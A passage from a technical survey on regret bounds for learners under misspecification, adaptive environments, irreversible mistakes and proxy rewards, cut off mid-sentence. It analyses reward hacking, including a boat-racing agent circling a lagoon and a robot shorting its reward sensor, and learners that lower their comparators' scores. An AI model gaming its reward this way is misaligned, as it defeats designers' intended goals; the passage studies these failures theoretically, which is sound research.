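In a contextual bandit with ten actions, a random action agrees with any given policy one time in ten, so the learner learns something about a tenth of the class, on average, from each round. In a 20-step task with ten actions per step, a random sequence of actions agrees with a given policy at every step only once in 10^20 attempts, so the learner learns very little about most policies from most episodes.

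This is why the lower bound that Jia and colleagues restate, of order min{A^H, |Π|, S × A}/ε², has no logarithm. Each quantity in the minimum corresponds to a way of learning. The learner can try every policy in turn, which takes about |Π|/ε² episodes. If there are few states, it can learn how each action works in each state. Or it can act at random and reweight the episodes that happen to match each policy. This is inverse propensity weighting over whole sequences, and the variance of its estimates grows like A^H. The best of the three comes close to the lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

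Suppose the learner has to come within 0.01 of the best policy in the class. For the contextual bandit, the figures below are the number of rounds after which EXP4's bound falls to 0.01 per round. For the sequential task, they are the order of the lower bound for the hardest classes of each size, when A^H and S × A both exceed the number of policies.

| Number of policies | Contextual bandit, 10 actions | Sequential task, hardest class |
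|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million rounds | 10 million episodes |
| 10^12 | 5.5 million rounds | 10^16 episodes |

Some large classes are much easier than this. Jia and colleagues describe one in which each policy takes action 1 in a single state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. With enough states, the minimum in the lower bound is 2^H, but about H³/ε² episodes suffice. A policy in the class takes action 1 at most once per episode, so the learner can cover the whole class with H exploratory policies, each taking action 1 at a different step.

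To capture this, they define the spanning capacity of a class. In a process without randomness, the policies in the class can together reach some number of state–action pairs at each step. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all such processes. In a contextual bandit, it is at most the number of actions. If the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, the spanning capacity determines how much data it needs, up to factors that depend on H and log|Π|. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is necessary for learning from little data, but not sufficient.

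Li's thesis systematically compares kinds of access that might reduce the amount of data needed, including a simulator that can return to any state the learner has already visited and varied starting states chosen to cover the situations that matter. Li proves that neither alone is enough in general for agnostic learning, even when the process has a fairly simple hidden structure. With both, a new algorithm can learn efficiently in processes where a few underlying states generate a huge variety of observations, such as camera images. A designer who can't shrink the policy class may therefore do better to improve the simulator than to collect more ordinary episodes.

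The alternative is to make assumptions about the class. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, assume roughly that if no small step within the class would improve a policy, that policy is already close to the best in the class. They also assume that the class contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Under these assumptions, several algorithms that improve a policy step by step need an amount of data that doesn't grow with the number of states. The result holds even if the class excludes the optimal policy. If the first assumption holds only approximately, however, some error remains no matter how long the algorithm runs.

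### When an expert's advice misleads

An expert can tell the learner which actions are worth trying, which might seem to remove the difficulty. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) propose an algorithm called AggreVaTe that uses an expert in this way. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action. The expert then takes over, and the algorithm records the cost from there to the end. A no-regret algorithm uses all the costs recorded so far to choose the next policy.

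For a task of H steps, their guarantee has the form

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + H × (class error + regret) + a term that vanishes with more training.

The class error measures how well the best single policy in the class does on the states the learner visited during training. It is the average extra cost of taking that policy's action instead of the best available one, if the expert takes over afterwards. With enough training the regret goes to zero, but the class error remains. With 100 steps and a class error of 0.02 per step, the learner's total cost could still be 2 units higher than the expert's.

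The resulting policy can be much worse than the best one in the class. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble. No policy in the class can stay on that road, but some can drive the long one safely.

Suppose the expert scores 10 on the narrow road and would score 15 on the long one (lower is better). The best policy in the class would score 18 on the long road, and every policy in the class would score 100 on the narrow one because it would go over the edge. At the fork, the algorithm compares 10 with 15, as if the expert would do the rest of the driving. So it learns to take the narrow road and scores 100. The class gap is only 8 and the regret is zero, yet the learner does 90 worse than the expert. The guarantee still holds because the class error is large on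 the narrow road, but it is too loose to be useful.

Comparing the learner with a policy outside the class would expose this failure, since even a clumsy driver on the long road does far better than the learner. A large class error on the training data is another warning sign.

Li shows that the problem also affects algorithms other than AggreVaTe. If the expert's policy belongs to the class, the amount of data that AggreVaTe needs grows only with log|Π| and with the numbers of actions and steps. If it doesn't, for some classes any algorithm needs an amount of data at least proportional to the spanning capacity. In Li's construction, the expert can recover from almost any early choice, so it rates nearly all early actions as equally good. The policies in the class lack that skill and can earn full reward only by taking one particular sequence of early actions, which the expert's ratings don't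 help the learner find. The class gap here is zero, because the best policy in the class earns as much as the expert.

### When the value model is wrong

Many learners fit a model that predicts the reward of each action and then choose the action with the highest prediction, rather than searching a list of policies. In this literature, "misspecification" means that no model in the learner's set matches the true average rewards. This problem differs from a wrong proxy because the learner may receive exactly the rewards the designers want but have a model that is too simple to predict them.

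If the best model is off by as much as ρ, the error can reduce the learner's reward on every round. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) cites results in which LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear models, has regret of at least order ρT over T rounds in the worst case. With ρ = 0.05 and a million rounds, ρT is 50,000.

They use a small example with two actions and no noise. In the model, action 1's reward is always three times action 2's, so the predicted rewards are 3θ and θ, where the learner estimates θ. Suppose the true rewards are 20 and 3. Whatever mix of the two actions the data contains, the estimate of θ lies between 3 and 6.7, so the model always correctly predicts a higher reward for action 1. The θ that minimizes the larger of the two prediction errors gives an error of 2.75 on each action, well below the gap of 17 between the true rewards.

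Now suppose the true rewards are 18 and 20. The estimate of θ is between 6 and 20, so the model still ranks action 1 higher, and the learner loses 2 on every round. The set of models includes negative values of θ, which rank action 2 higher, so the learner can express the best policy and the class gap is zero. The learner fails because the model that best fits the rewards ranks the actions wrongly. An algorithm like EXP4 that chose directly between "always action 1" and "always action 2" would find the right one.

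Small prediction errors can be harmless, because the best action still has the highest prediction if every prediction is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. Banerjee and Gopalan credit two 2023 papers, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, with sublinear regret bounds for errors that are small compared with the gaps. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm must be given the gap in advance.

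Their own result shows that even large errors can be harmless. When the two actions have true rewards of 20 and 18, the smallest achievable error is 8.5, far more than the gap of 2 between the rewards. But every estimate of θ is positive, so the learner always picks action 1 and loses nothing. Their general condition is that the fitted model ranks the best action first, whatever mix of actions produced the data. Under this condition, LinUCB and a simpler algorithm that sometimes explores at random both have regret of order √T.

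This helps explain why learners with crude models often behave well. It is harder to use as a guarantee, because checking the condition requires the true rewards. A designer with this model can't tell whether the two actions' rewards are 20 and 18 or 18 and 20 without trying both and comparing their averages.

### Adding a penalty for leaving a reference policy

RLHF penalizes a policy for drifting from a reference policy, usually the language model before this training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a number η, so a large η means a weak penalty. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus this penalty gives each action the reference policy's probability times e^(η × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

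Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, derive regret bounds for this setting when the reward model is wrong. Let ζ be the largest error that the best model in the set makes for any context and action. For contextual bandits, their bound is of order

η × (a statistical term that grows slowly with T + Tζ²).

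The model error still adds regret on every round, but the amount now depends on the square of the error. With ζ = 0.05 and η = 1, it is of order 0.0025 per round, compared with order 0.05 in the worst case without a penalty. The square appears because the best policy under the penalty shifts its probabilities smoothly as the reward estimates change, and a small shift close to the optimum adds very little regret.

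In tasks of H steps, the corresponding term is ηH³ζ² per episode. With 20 steps, ζ = 0.05 and η = 1, the term is 20, the highest reward possible in an episode, so the bound guarantees nothing. With ζ = 0.01 it is 0.8. The basic algorithms also require ζ as an input, although Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses and selecting among them. The bounds don't cover settings where the model is occasionally very wrong.

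The comparator here is the best policy after subtracting the penalty, and that policy may get little actual reward. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1, a bad one gives 0, and the reference policy takes the good action 1% of the time. With η = 1, the comparator takes the good action only 2.7% of the time, so a learner with zero regret averages 0.027 per round when it could get 1. With η = 10, the comparator takes the good action 99.5% of the time, but the model-error term in the regret bound is ten times larger. Weakening the penalty therefore acts similarly to enlarging a policy class, in that it improves the comparator but worsens the regret bound.

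## Scoring comparators when actions change what follows

The second of the four terms compares the learner's average proxy reward with what the best policy in the class would have averaged if it had chosen every action from the start. In a bandit, a regret bound makes that comparison, because one round's action doesn't affect the rewards available in the next. When actions have lasting effects, regret as usually defined no longer does.

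Suppose 3% of visitors click if the news site always shows accurate headlines. If it shows misleading ones, disappointed readers leave within days, and from then on only 1% of visitors click on either kind. After a million visitors, the misleading site has received about 10,000 clicks, whereas a site that had been accurate from the start would have received 30,000. Standard regret instead compares the misleading site with showing accurate headlines to the same remaining visitors, which would also have produced about 10,000 clicks. The regret is therefore roughly zero, because the learner lowered the score of the policy it is compared with when it drove readers away.

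### The two formulas

Let r_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the reward in round t if the actions so far were x_1 to x_t. The learner's actions are X_1 to X_T, and each comparator repeats one action y forever. Then, in expectation,

Standard regret = max over y of Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y) − Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t)

Policy regret = max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t).

The formulas differ only in the history that comes before the comparator's action. Researchers call whatever produces the rewards an adversary, even if it isn't hostile. The formulas agree when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that its rewards don't depend on past actions, but they can differ enormously when it is adaptive, meaning that its rewards do. Arora and colleagues point out that in the adaptive case, the comparator's score in standard regret describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the learner's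 original actions while the learner takes the comparator's instead.

A learner can therefore get low standard regret by earning more or by lowering its comparators' scores. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that does the latter as "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one action makes every action earn 0 in the next round. A learner that always repeats it earns nothing from round two on, but comparators scored on the same history also earn nothing in those rounds, so the learner's regret never exceeds 1.

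### When the first action decides everything

Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

The proof takes any learner and an action y that it plays first with probability p > 0. In the first round, every action earns 1. From the second round on, every action earns 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise, so the learner's later choices don't affect its reward.

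Within each round all actions earn the same, so standard regret is zero. But with probability p the learner earns nothing after the first round, while a policy that always plays some other action earns 1 in every round. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), or about pT. With two actions, the learner must play one of them first with probability at least 1/2. In an environment where playing that action first eliminates all later rewards, its policy regret over a million rounds is at least about 500,000.

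More exploration can't help, because the learner sees nothing before its first action that reveals which action is ruinous. The environment in the proof is tailored to the learner, but the designers of a real system may not be able to rule out a similar one.

Policy regret can grow linearly even when no single mistake is fatal. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, works like EXP4 but weights single actions instead of policies. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will play it in that round. The probabilities drift towards equality, so with ten actions EXP3 loses about 0.1 per round. Always playing any one action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

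### Environments that forget

Both of these adversaries have unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A fee for changing actions is a simple case, with m = 1. Their mini-batch construction converts an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
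2. At the start of each block, get one action from the bandit algorithm and play it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average reward, as if the block had been a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the current action and the m before it are all the same. The reward is then what that action would have earned if the learner had always played it. The two ways of scoring a comparator can differ only in the first m rounds of each block, by at most 1 per round. If the original algorithm has standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then policy regret is at most

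τ × R(T/τ) + m × T/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each of which counts for τ rounds. The second covers the start of each block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end.

If R(J) is √J, the first term equals √(τT). Longer blocks raise this term because the algorithm learns from fewer averages, but they lower the second term. A block length of T^(1/3) makes both terms grow like T^(2/3). With a million rounds, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds. The algorithm's regret is √10,000 = 100 measured in blocks, or 10,000 measured in rounds. The original algorithm's regret in an ordinary bandit would be 1,000.

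The second term adds 10,000 × m. If m is 10, the bound is about 110,000, or 0.11 per round. A designer who knows m can lower it to about 44,000 by lengthening the blocks to 464 rounds.

Arora and colleagues left open whether the rate of T^(2/3) was necessary. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) shows that it is, even with two actions and a fee for switching, if losses may drift over time. In the hard case, the learner can learn which action is better only by switching between them. It needs about T^(2/3) switches to tell the actions apart well enough, and the fees for those switches add up to about T^(2/3). *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extends the lower bound to losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines the rate to (T/log T)^(2/3).

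Limiting the environment's memory is one workable assumption. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) uses another, which allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the environment's reactions to about √T. A large switching fee could violate the limit on reactions, although it requires a memory of only one round.

### Agents that share a workspace with their past

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies policy regret to language-model agents. Before each coding task, a selector picks a configuration (a prompt and a set of model weights). The agent then edits code in a workspace that the next configuration inherits. The selector is compared with the best single configuration used from the start, in the workspace that configuration would have produced.

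The excess failures split exactly into three parts. Suppose an agent that can change only its prompt fails 300 tasks out of 1,000. It would fail 240 if it used the best single prompt throughout, and 200 with the best combination of prompt and weights. If each prompt the agent chose had worked in the workspace that prompt alone would have produced, the agent would fail 250.

| Part | Calculation | Excess failures |
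|---|---|---|
| Selection | 250 − 240 | 10 |
| Restriction to prompts | 240 − 200 | 40 |
| Effect of the inherited workspace | 300 − 250 | 50 |
| Total | 300 − 200 | 100 |

The second part is a class gap. The third part can be negative, because one configuration may leave behind work that helps the next. In the simulations, switching less often reduced losses when mixed histories were harmful and increased losses when they were helpful.

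They also show how much a learner gains from seeing how other configurations would have done. If it can rerun every configuration in its own copy of the workspace, it can achieve policy regret of order √T. Their method usually keeps the current configuration and switches only occasionally, so few rounds are affected by a recent change. For ten configurations, m = 1 and a million rounds, their formulas give these bounds:

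| What the learner observes each round | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|
| Every configuration, each on its own history | about 3,200 |
| One configuration, on its own history | about 7,400 |
| Only the result of the configuration in use | about 68,000 |

All three bounds assume that a choice stops mattering after m rounds. This is a strong assumption for a persistent workspace. If an agent deletes a file that has no backup, clearing the agent's conversation history does not restore the file.

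### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some environments no learner can have both low policy regret and low standard regret. Low policy regret therefore doesn't guarantee low standard regret, even though policy regret might seem to be the stricter standard.

A slight variation on their example has two actions and the following rewards:

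- 1/2 for repeating an action that the learner also played in the last two rounds
- 3/4 for changing action after playing the same one twice
- 0 if the last two actions differed

A learner that always repeats one action earns 1/2 per round. The best constant comparator also earns 1/2 per round when scored on the history its own actions would produce, so the learner's policy regret is zero. But on the learner's history, the other action would have earned 3/4 in every round, so the learner's standard regret after T rounds is about T/4, or 250,000 after a million rounds.

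No sequence of actions can keep both policy regret and standard regret sublinear. Each change of action earns 3/4 but is followed by a round that earns 0, so the two rounds average less than 1/2. A learner with sublinear policy regret must therefore repeat its previous action in nearly every round, which earns it about 1/2 per round. It plays one of the two actions at most half the time, and given the learner's history, that action would have averaged at least (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 5/8. Standard regret is therefore at least about T/8.

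In the original example, the reward for changing is 1 instead of 3/4. With a reward of 1, a learner that plays a, a, b, b, a, a and so on also averages 1/2 and has no regret of either kind, so this argument requires the lower reward.

The conflict disappears when two players repeatedly play a game and each uses a no-regret algorithm whose behaviour barely changes when the other player's last few actions change. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that both players then have sublinear policy regret as well. EXP3 is one such algorithm. Since neither player reacts much to recent actions, a comparator's score depends little on the history before it.

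### Opponents that respond to what the learner does

This stability condition excludes some of the most interesting opponents. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two players with low standard regret end up defecting and average 0.2 each. If both instead play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, they average 0.6 each.

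Tit-for-tat nevertheless has linear standard regret. On a history of mutual cooperation, the formula scores a defector as though the other player would keep cooperating, when in fact the other player would defect in the next round.

Liu and colleagues define a new measure, repeated policy regret, in which the comparators can also respond to past play and change over time. Tit-for-tat has sublinear regret under this measure. They prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret unless the comparator changes slowly and neither the comparator nor the opponents have perfect memory.

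Even if each player remembers only the last m rounds, players can carry older information forward through their own recent actions. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round looks back only one round, but it will defect forever after a single defection. Because limiting memory is not enough, Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of older events on a player's choices to fade exponentially. They show that sublinear regret is then possible, although their most general method relies on solving an optimization problem that may be computationally intractable.

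In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) gets a faster rate by assuming more about the opponent. In each episode, the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies according to a fixed rule, and similar policies get similar responses. The learner can therefore model the rule. It plays one policy per epoch, doubles the maximum length with each new epoch, and ends an epoch early if the data contradict its model.

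If no epoch ends early, a million episodes take only 20 epochs, compared with 10,000 blocks in the mini-batch construction, so policy changes affect much less of the run. Policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors, and a lower bound shows that the dependence on T can't be improved. Arora extends the result to memory that fades geometrically. However, the comparators are still fixed policies, whereas those of Liu and colleagues may change over time.

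### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

In reinforcement learning, regret usually compares the learner with what the optimal policy would have earned on its own trajectory, so it is already a form of policy regret. To keep it sublinear, many theorems assume that the Markov decision process is communicating, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. According to *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), the purpose is to ensure that the learner can always recover from a single wrong action.

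The bounds account for the difficulty of recovery through the diameter, D. This is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. D is infinite if there is an irreversible state. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT) for S states, A actions and T steps. With 100 states, 10 actions and a million steps, this expression reaches a million, the most any learner could lose, when D is 1,000.

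*REGAL* (2012) relaxes the assumption slightly, to allow extra states that every policy eventually leaves for good. But *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) proves that when allocation decisions change the state of the system, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every case without a similar condition on the states visited under the optimal policy.

Leike and colleagues define recoverability without relying on a list of states. They compare two learners at step t, one that has followed the optimal policy so far and one that has followed the worst. Both follow the optimal policy from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows.

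The share of value lost to a mistake depends on the horizon over which value is measured. If a robot needs 10 steps to get back to work after a mistake, it loses 10% of a 100-step horizon but only 0.1% of a 10,000-step horizon. With a fixed horizon, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery to satisfy the definition.

A learner can also be able to recover but may incur large losses in doing so. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) studies systems with known linear dynamics, where the learner steers towards paths that the benchmark policies would have taken. The learner's regret is at most the regret from choosing which path to follow, plus a constant times the cost of moving between paths. Quantities that no action can change don't add to this cost, because they are the same under every policy. An example is the total load in a network where the learner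 can move load around but can't change the total.

### Why guaranteed optimality requires trying everything

If mistakes may be irreversible, one could require only that the learner eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, a property called asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes a strong version, in which the learner's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit, from a weak one, in which its behaviour in the limit is optimal only on average over time.

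Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker guarantee than sublinear regret. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets zero reward from then on is asymptotically optimal, because no later action could improve its position. Leike and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal learner also has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets mild conditions. Without recoverability, the learner has no incentive to avoid traps.

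*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that requiring an agent to become optimal in every environment a computer program could describe drives it into traps. The result assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps returning to some situation but tries a certain action there only five times. Suppose also that a second environment is identical to the real one until the sixth try, after which it gives maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it passes up a chance of permanent maximum reward every time the situation recurs, so it never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences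 of actions, so the agent must try every finite sequence infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those sequences may be ruinous. If a sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually stops having recurring opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities.

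The result depends on how many environments the guarantee covers. The second environment in the proof is contrived, and a designer who can rule out hidden rewards behind dangerous actions doesn't need an agent that looks for them. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that no computable agent can meet the standard across all computable environments, so the theorem describes idealized agents. But the same conflict arises in smaller classes if they include an environment where the dangerous action is the best one.

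An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the prior assigns a 50% chance that it always gives 0. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent expects to lose more reward than it gains by trying again, so it stops trying action 1.

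Such an agent may avoid a trap, but it may also miss a good action forever. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that a different prior could lead the agent into the trap instead, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

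## Carrying a bound from the proxy reward to the intended reward

Suppose a learner has zero regret, its comparator class contains the optimal policy, and it can undo every mistake. The class gap and the regret term are then zero, but the learner may still do badly on the intended reward because the proxy reward is too low for the comparator or too high for the learner. Bounding those two errors requires an assumption about how the proxy can be wrong.

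### When the proxy can be wrong in any way

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies Markov decision processes in which the reward that the learner observes in a state may differ from the intended one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward.

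"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" defines regret as the total shortfall in intended reward over the run, compared with the optimal policy. It proves that if there is no limit on how the observed rewards can differ from the intended ones, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every intended reward r is replaced with 1 − r and the errors are changed so that the learner observes the same rewards in both. The learner therefore behaves identically in both. If it earns a total intended reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

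Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The policy that earned m there earns t − m in the mirror image, which is the highest total possible. The learner's shortfalls are therefore

original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Starting from the environment where M − m is largest completes the proof, since that difference is the largest shortfall any policy can have.

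For example, suppose that over 100 steps M is 90 and m is 10. A learner that earns 90 in the original has no shortfall there but falls short by 80 in the mirror image. A learner that earns 50 falls short by 40 in both, and every learner falls short by at least 40 in one of them.

The robot in the shower has the same problem. It does badly by staying there if the shower reward is false, and by baking cakes instead if the cake reward is false and the shower reward is correct. More experience doesn't help, because the robot would observe the same rewards in both cases. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every possible error removes any connection between the proxy reward and the intended reward. But it means a regret theorem that holds for any reward function implies nothing about the intended reward without an assumption that connects the two.

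### When only a few states are corrupt

One such connection is a limit on how many states have a wrong reward. Everitt and colleagues call some states safe and the other n states risky, and they assume that the proxy is correct in every safe state and in all but a few risky ones. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other, can stay in any state, and can find high rewards in many states. At least half the risky states have an intended reward of 1/2 or more, and at least nine-tenths have 1/10 or more.

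Even so, two corrupt states are enough for the average shortfall per step to approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. This limit is 0.9 for ten risky states and 0.99 for a hundred. Suppose ten risky states have intended rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the safe states have 0.1, and the proxy swaps the rewards of the best and worst risky states. A learner with low regret on the proxy explores, finds the state with a proxy reward of 1, and stays there. It earns an intended reward of 0.1 per step, when it could have earned 1 in the best risky state, where the proxy reward is 0.1.

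A learner that knows two states may be corrupt can still do as badly as the naive one. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected intended reward under its prior. For almost any prior, there are observations that leave a single state with the highest expected intended reward, and the learner settles there after visiting every state. Some environment in the class produces those same observations but gives that state an intended reward of 1/n and another state an intended reward of 1.

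This result is a worst case. Averaged over its own prior, the Bayesian learner does as well as any policy can, so the result matters most to someone who doesn't trust the prior. The problem arises because the learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that contradicts a corrupt reward. To address this, Everitt and colleagues propose giving the learner feedback about states it is not in and adding some randomness to its choices.

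### When the error is small everywhere

Now suppose that the proxy is within ε of the intended reward for every action in every situation. V̂(π) and V(π) average the two rewards over the same behaviour, so they also differ by at most ε. The proxy can therefore underrate the comparator by at most ε and overrate the learner by at most ε, which gives

shortfall ≤ class gap + Regret(T)/T + 2ε.

The full 2ε loss can occur. Suppose two actions have intended rewards of 0.60 and 0.50, and the proxy gives 0.55 for both, so ε is 0.05. A learner that always takes the worse action has zero proxy regret but loses 0.10 in intended reward per round.

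Longer training doesn't reduce this loss. With ε = 0.01 and a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, the proxy's error could add a loss of up to 20,000, twenty times the regret. A better algorithm with a regret of 100 would barely change the total.

A constant overestimate still cancels when the two reward-error terms are added. If the proxy reward always exceeds the intended reward by between 9.9 and 10.1, the loss from its errors is at most 0.2.

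Everitt and colleagues considered but rejected the assumption that the error is small everywhere, because all their motivating examples violate it. In the lagoon and shower examples, the observed reward is high and the intended reward is small or zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε is then close to 1 and the bound excludes nothing. In the three-context example, ε is exactly 1, so the bound allows a loss of 2 when the actual shortfall is 0.267. The assumption suits a sensor with a known tolerance better than a reward that a learner might exploit.

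### Small average error under a reference policy

Designers seldom know the proxy's largest error, but they can estimate an average. They can sample responses from a reference policy, such as a language model before further training, ask experts to score them, and compare those scores with the proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the proxy's quality in this way. For a given prompt, let Δ(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its intended reward, and let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives that response. The mean squared error is

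ε² = Σ π_ref(y) × Δ(y)².

From here on, ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy and no longer a limit on every error.

This average mostly reflects the responses that the reference policy gives often. To apply it to another policy π, we need to know how much π differs from the reference policy. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), so w(y) is 10 if π gives the response y ten times as often as the reference policy does. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average of w(y) over the responses that π gives.

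| Policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| The reference policy itself | 1 |
| Samples only the reference policy's correct answers, when 5% of its answers are correct | 20 |
| Always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries | 1,000 |
| Sometimes gives a response that the reference policy never gives | infinite |

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares, connects the coverage coefficient to the error:

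V̂(π) − V(π) = Σ π(y) Δ(y)

= Σ π_ref(y) × w(y) × Δ(y)

≤ √(Σ π_ref(y) w(y)²) × √(Σ π_ref(y) Δ(y)²)

= √(C(π) × ε²).

The last step uses π_ref(y) × w(y) = π(y), which turns the first sum into the average of w under π. The same bound applies to V(π) − V̂(π).

No smaller limit would be valid in general. Suppose the proxy is correct except for one response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time and the proxy overrates by 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε is 0.05. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the limit is √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5, which equals the proxy's error for that policy.

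Coverage can get much worse over long sequences. If a policy always takes an action that the reference policy would take half the time, its coverage coefficient is 2 after one step but about a million after 20. With ε = 0.05, the limit is then about 51, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. However, Huang and colleagues cite work in which standard language models cover desirable responses well on common tasks.

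### The comparator and the learner need separate coverage

The inequality applies to the comparator and the learner separately, each with its own coverage coefficient. In the three-context example, suppose designers check the proxy on a reference policy that takes the best action 98% of the time and each of the other two actions 1% of the time. The proxy is wrong only about action 3 in context C, which the reference policy rarely takes. The second row of the table below shows the same check with a reference policy that takes each of the other two actions only 0.01% of the time.

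| Chance of each wrong action | ε | Limit on comparator's error | Learner's coverage | Limit on learner's error | Learner's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.058 | 0.058 | 34 | 0.337 | 0.333 |
| 0.01% | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 3,334 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With the more careful reference policy, the proxy looks ten times as accurate. The limit for the comparator also falls tenfold, because the comparator behaves much like the reference policy. But the learner is no safer than before. It always takes action 3 in context C, so its coverage coefficient rises by the same factor as the mean squared error falls.

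A learner that maximises the proxy goes wherever the proxy is highest, even if the reference policy rarely goes there. Unless something keeps the learner close to the reference policy, the learner's coverage coefficient can be arbitrarily large, and a small average error does not bound how much the proxy overrates the learner.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive two bounds from this difference in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They first subtract the proxy's average error in each context, because an error that is the same for every action can't change which action looks best. σ is the root-mean-square error that remains. A greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, has a shortfall of at most 2σ√(C_all − 1), where C_all is a coverage coefficient that allows for every action that some model in the class ranks highest. A pessimistic learner, which subtracts σ√(C(π)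 − 1) from each policy's estimated value before choosing, has a shortfall of at most 2σ√(C(π*) − 1), where π* is the optimal policy.

With the first reference policy in the table and a class of models that could rank any action highest, C_all is 100 and C(π*) is 1.02. The greedy learner's bound is 1.14, which is vacuous, and the pessimistic learner's is 0.016. However, the pessimistic learner needs to know the reference policy's probabilities and a usable upper limit on σ.

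### The price of a distant comparator

Pessimism deals with the learner's coverage but can't remove the comparator's. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference policy permits, there are an intended reward, a proxy with mean squared error of at most ε², and a comparator with coverage of at most C for which

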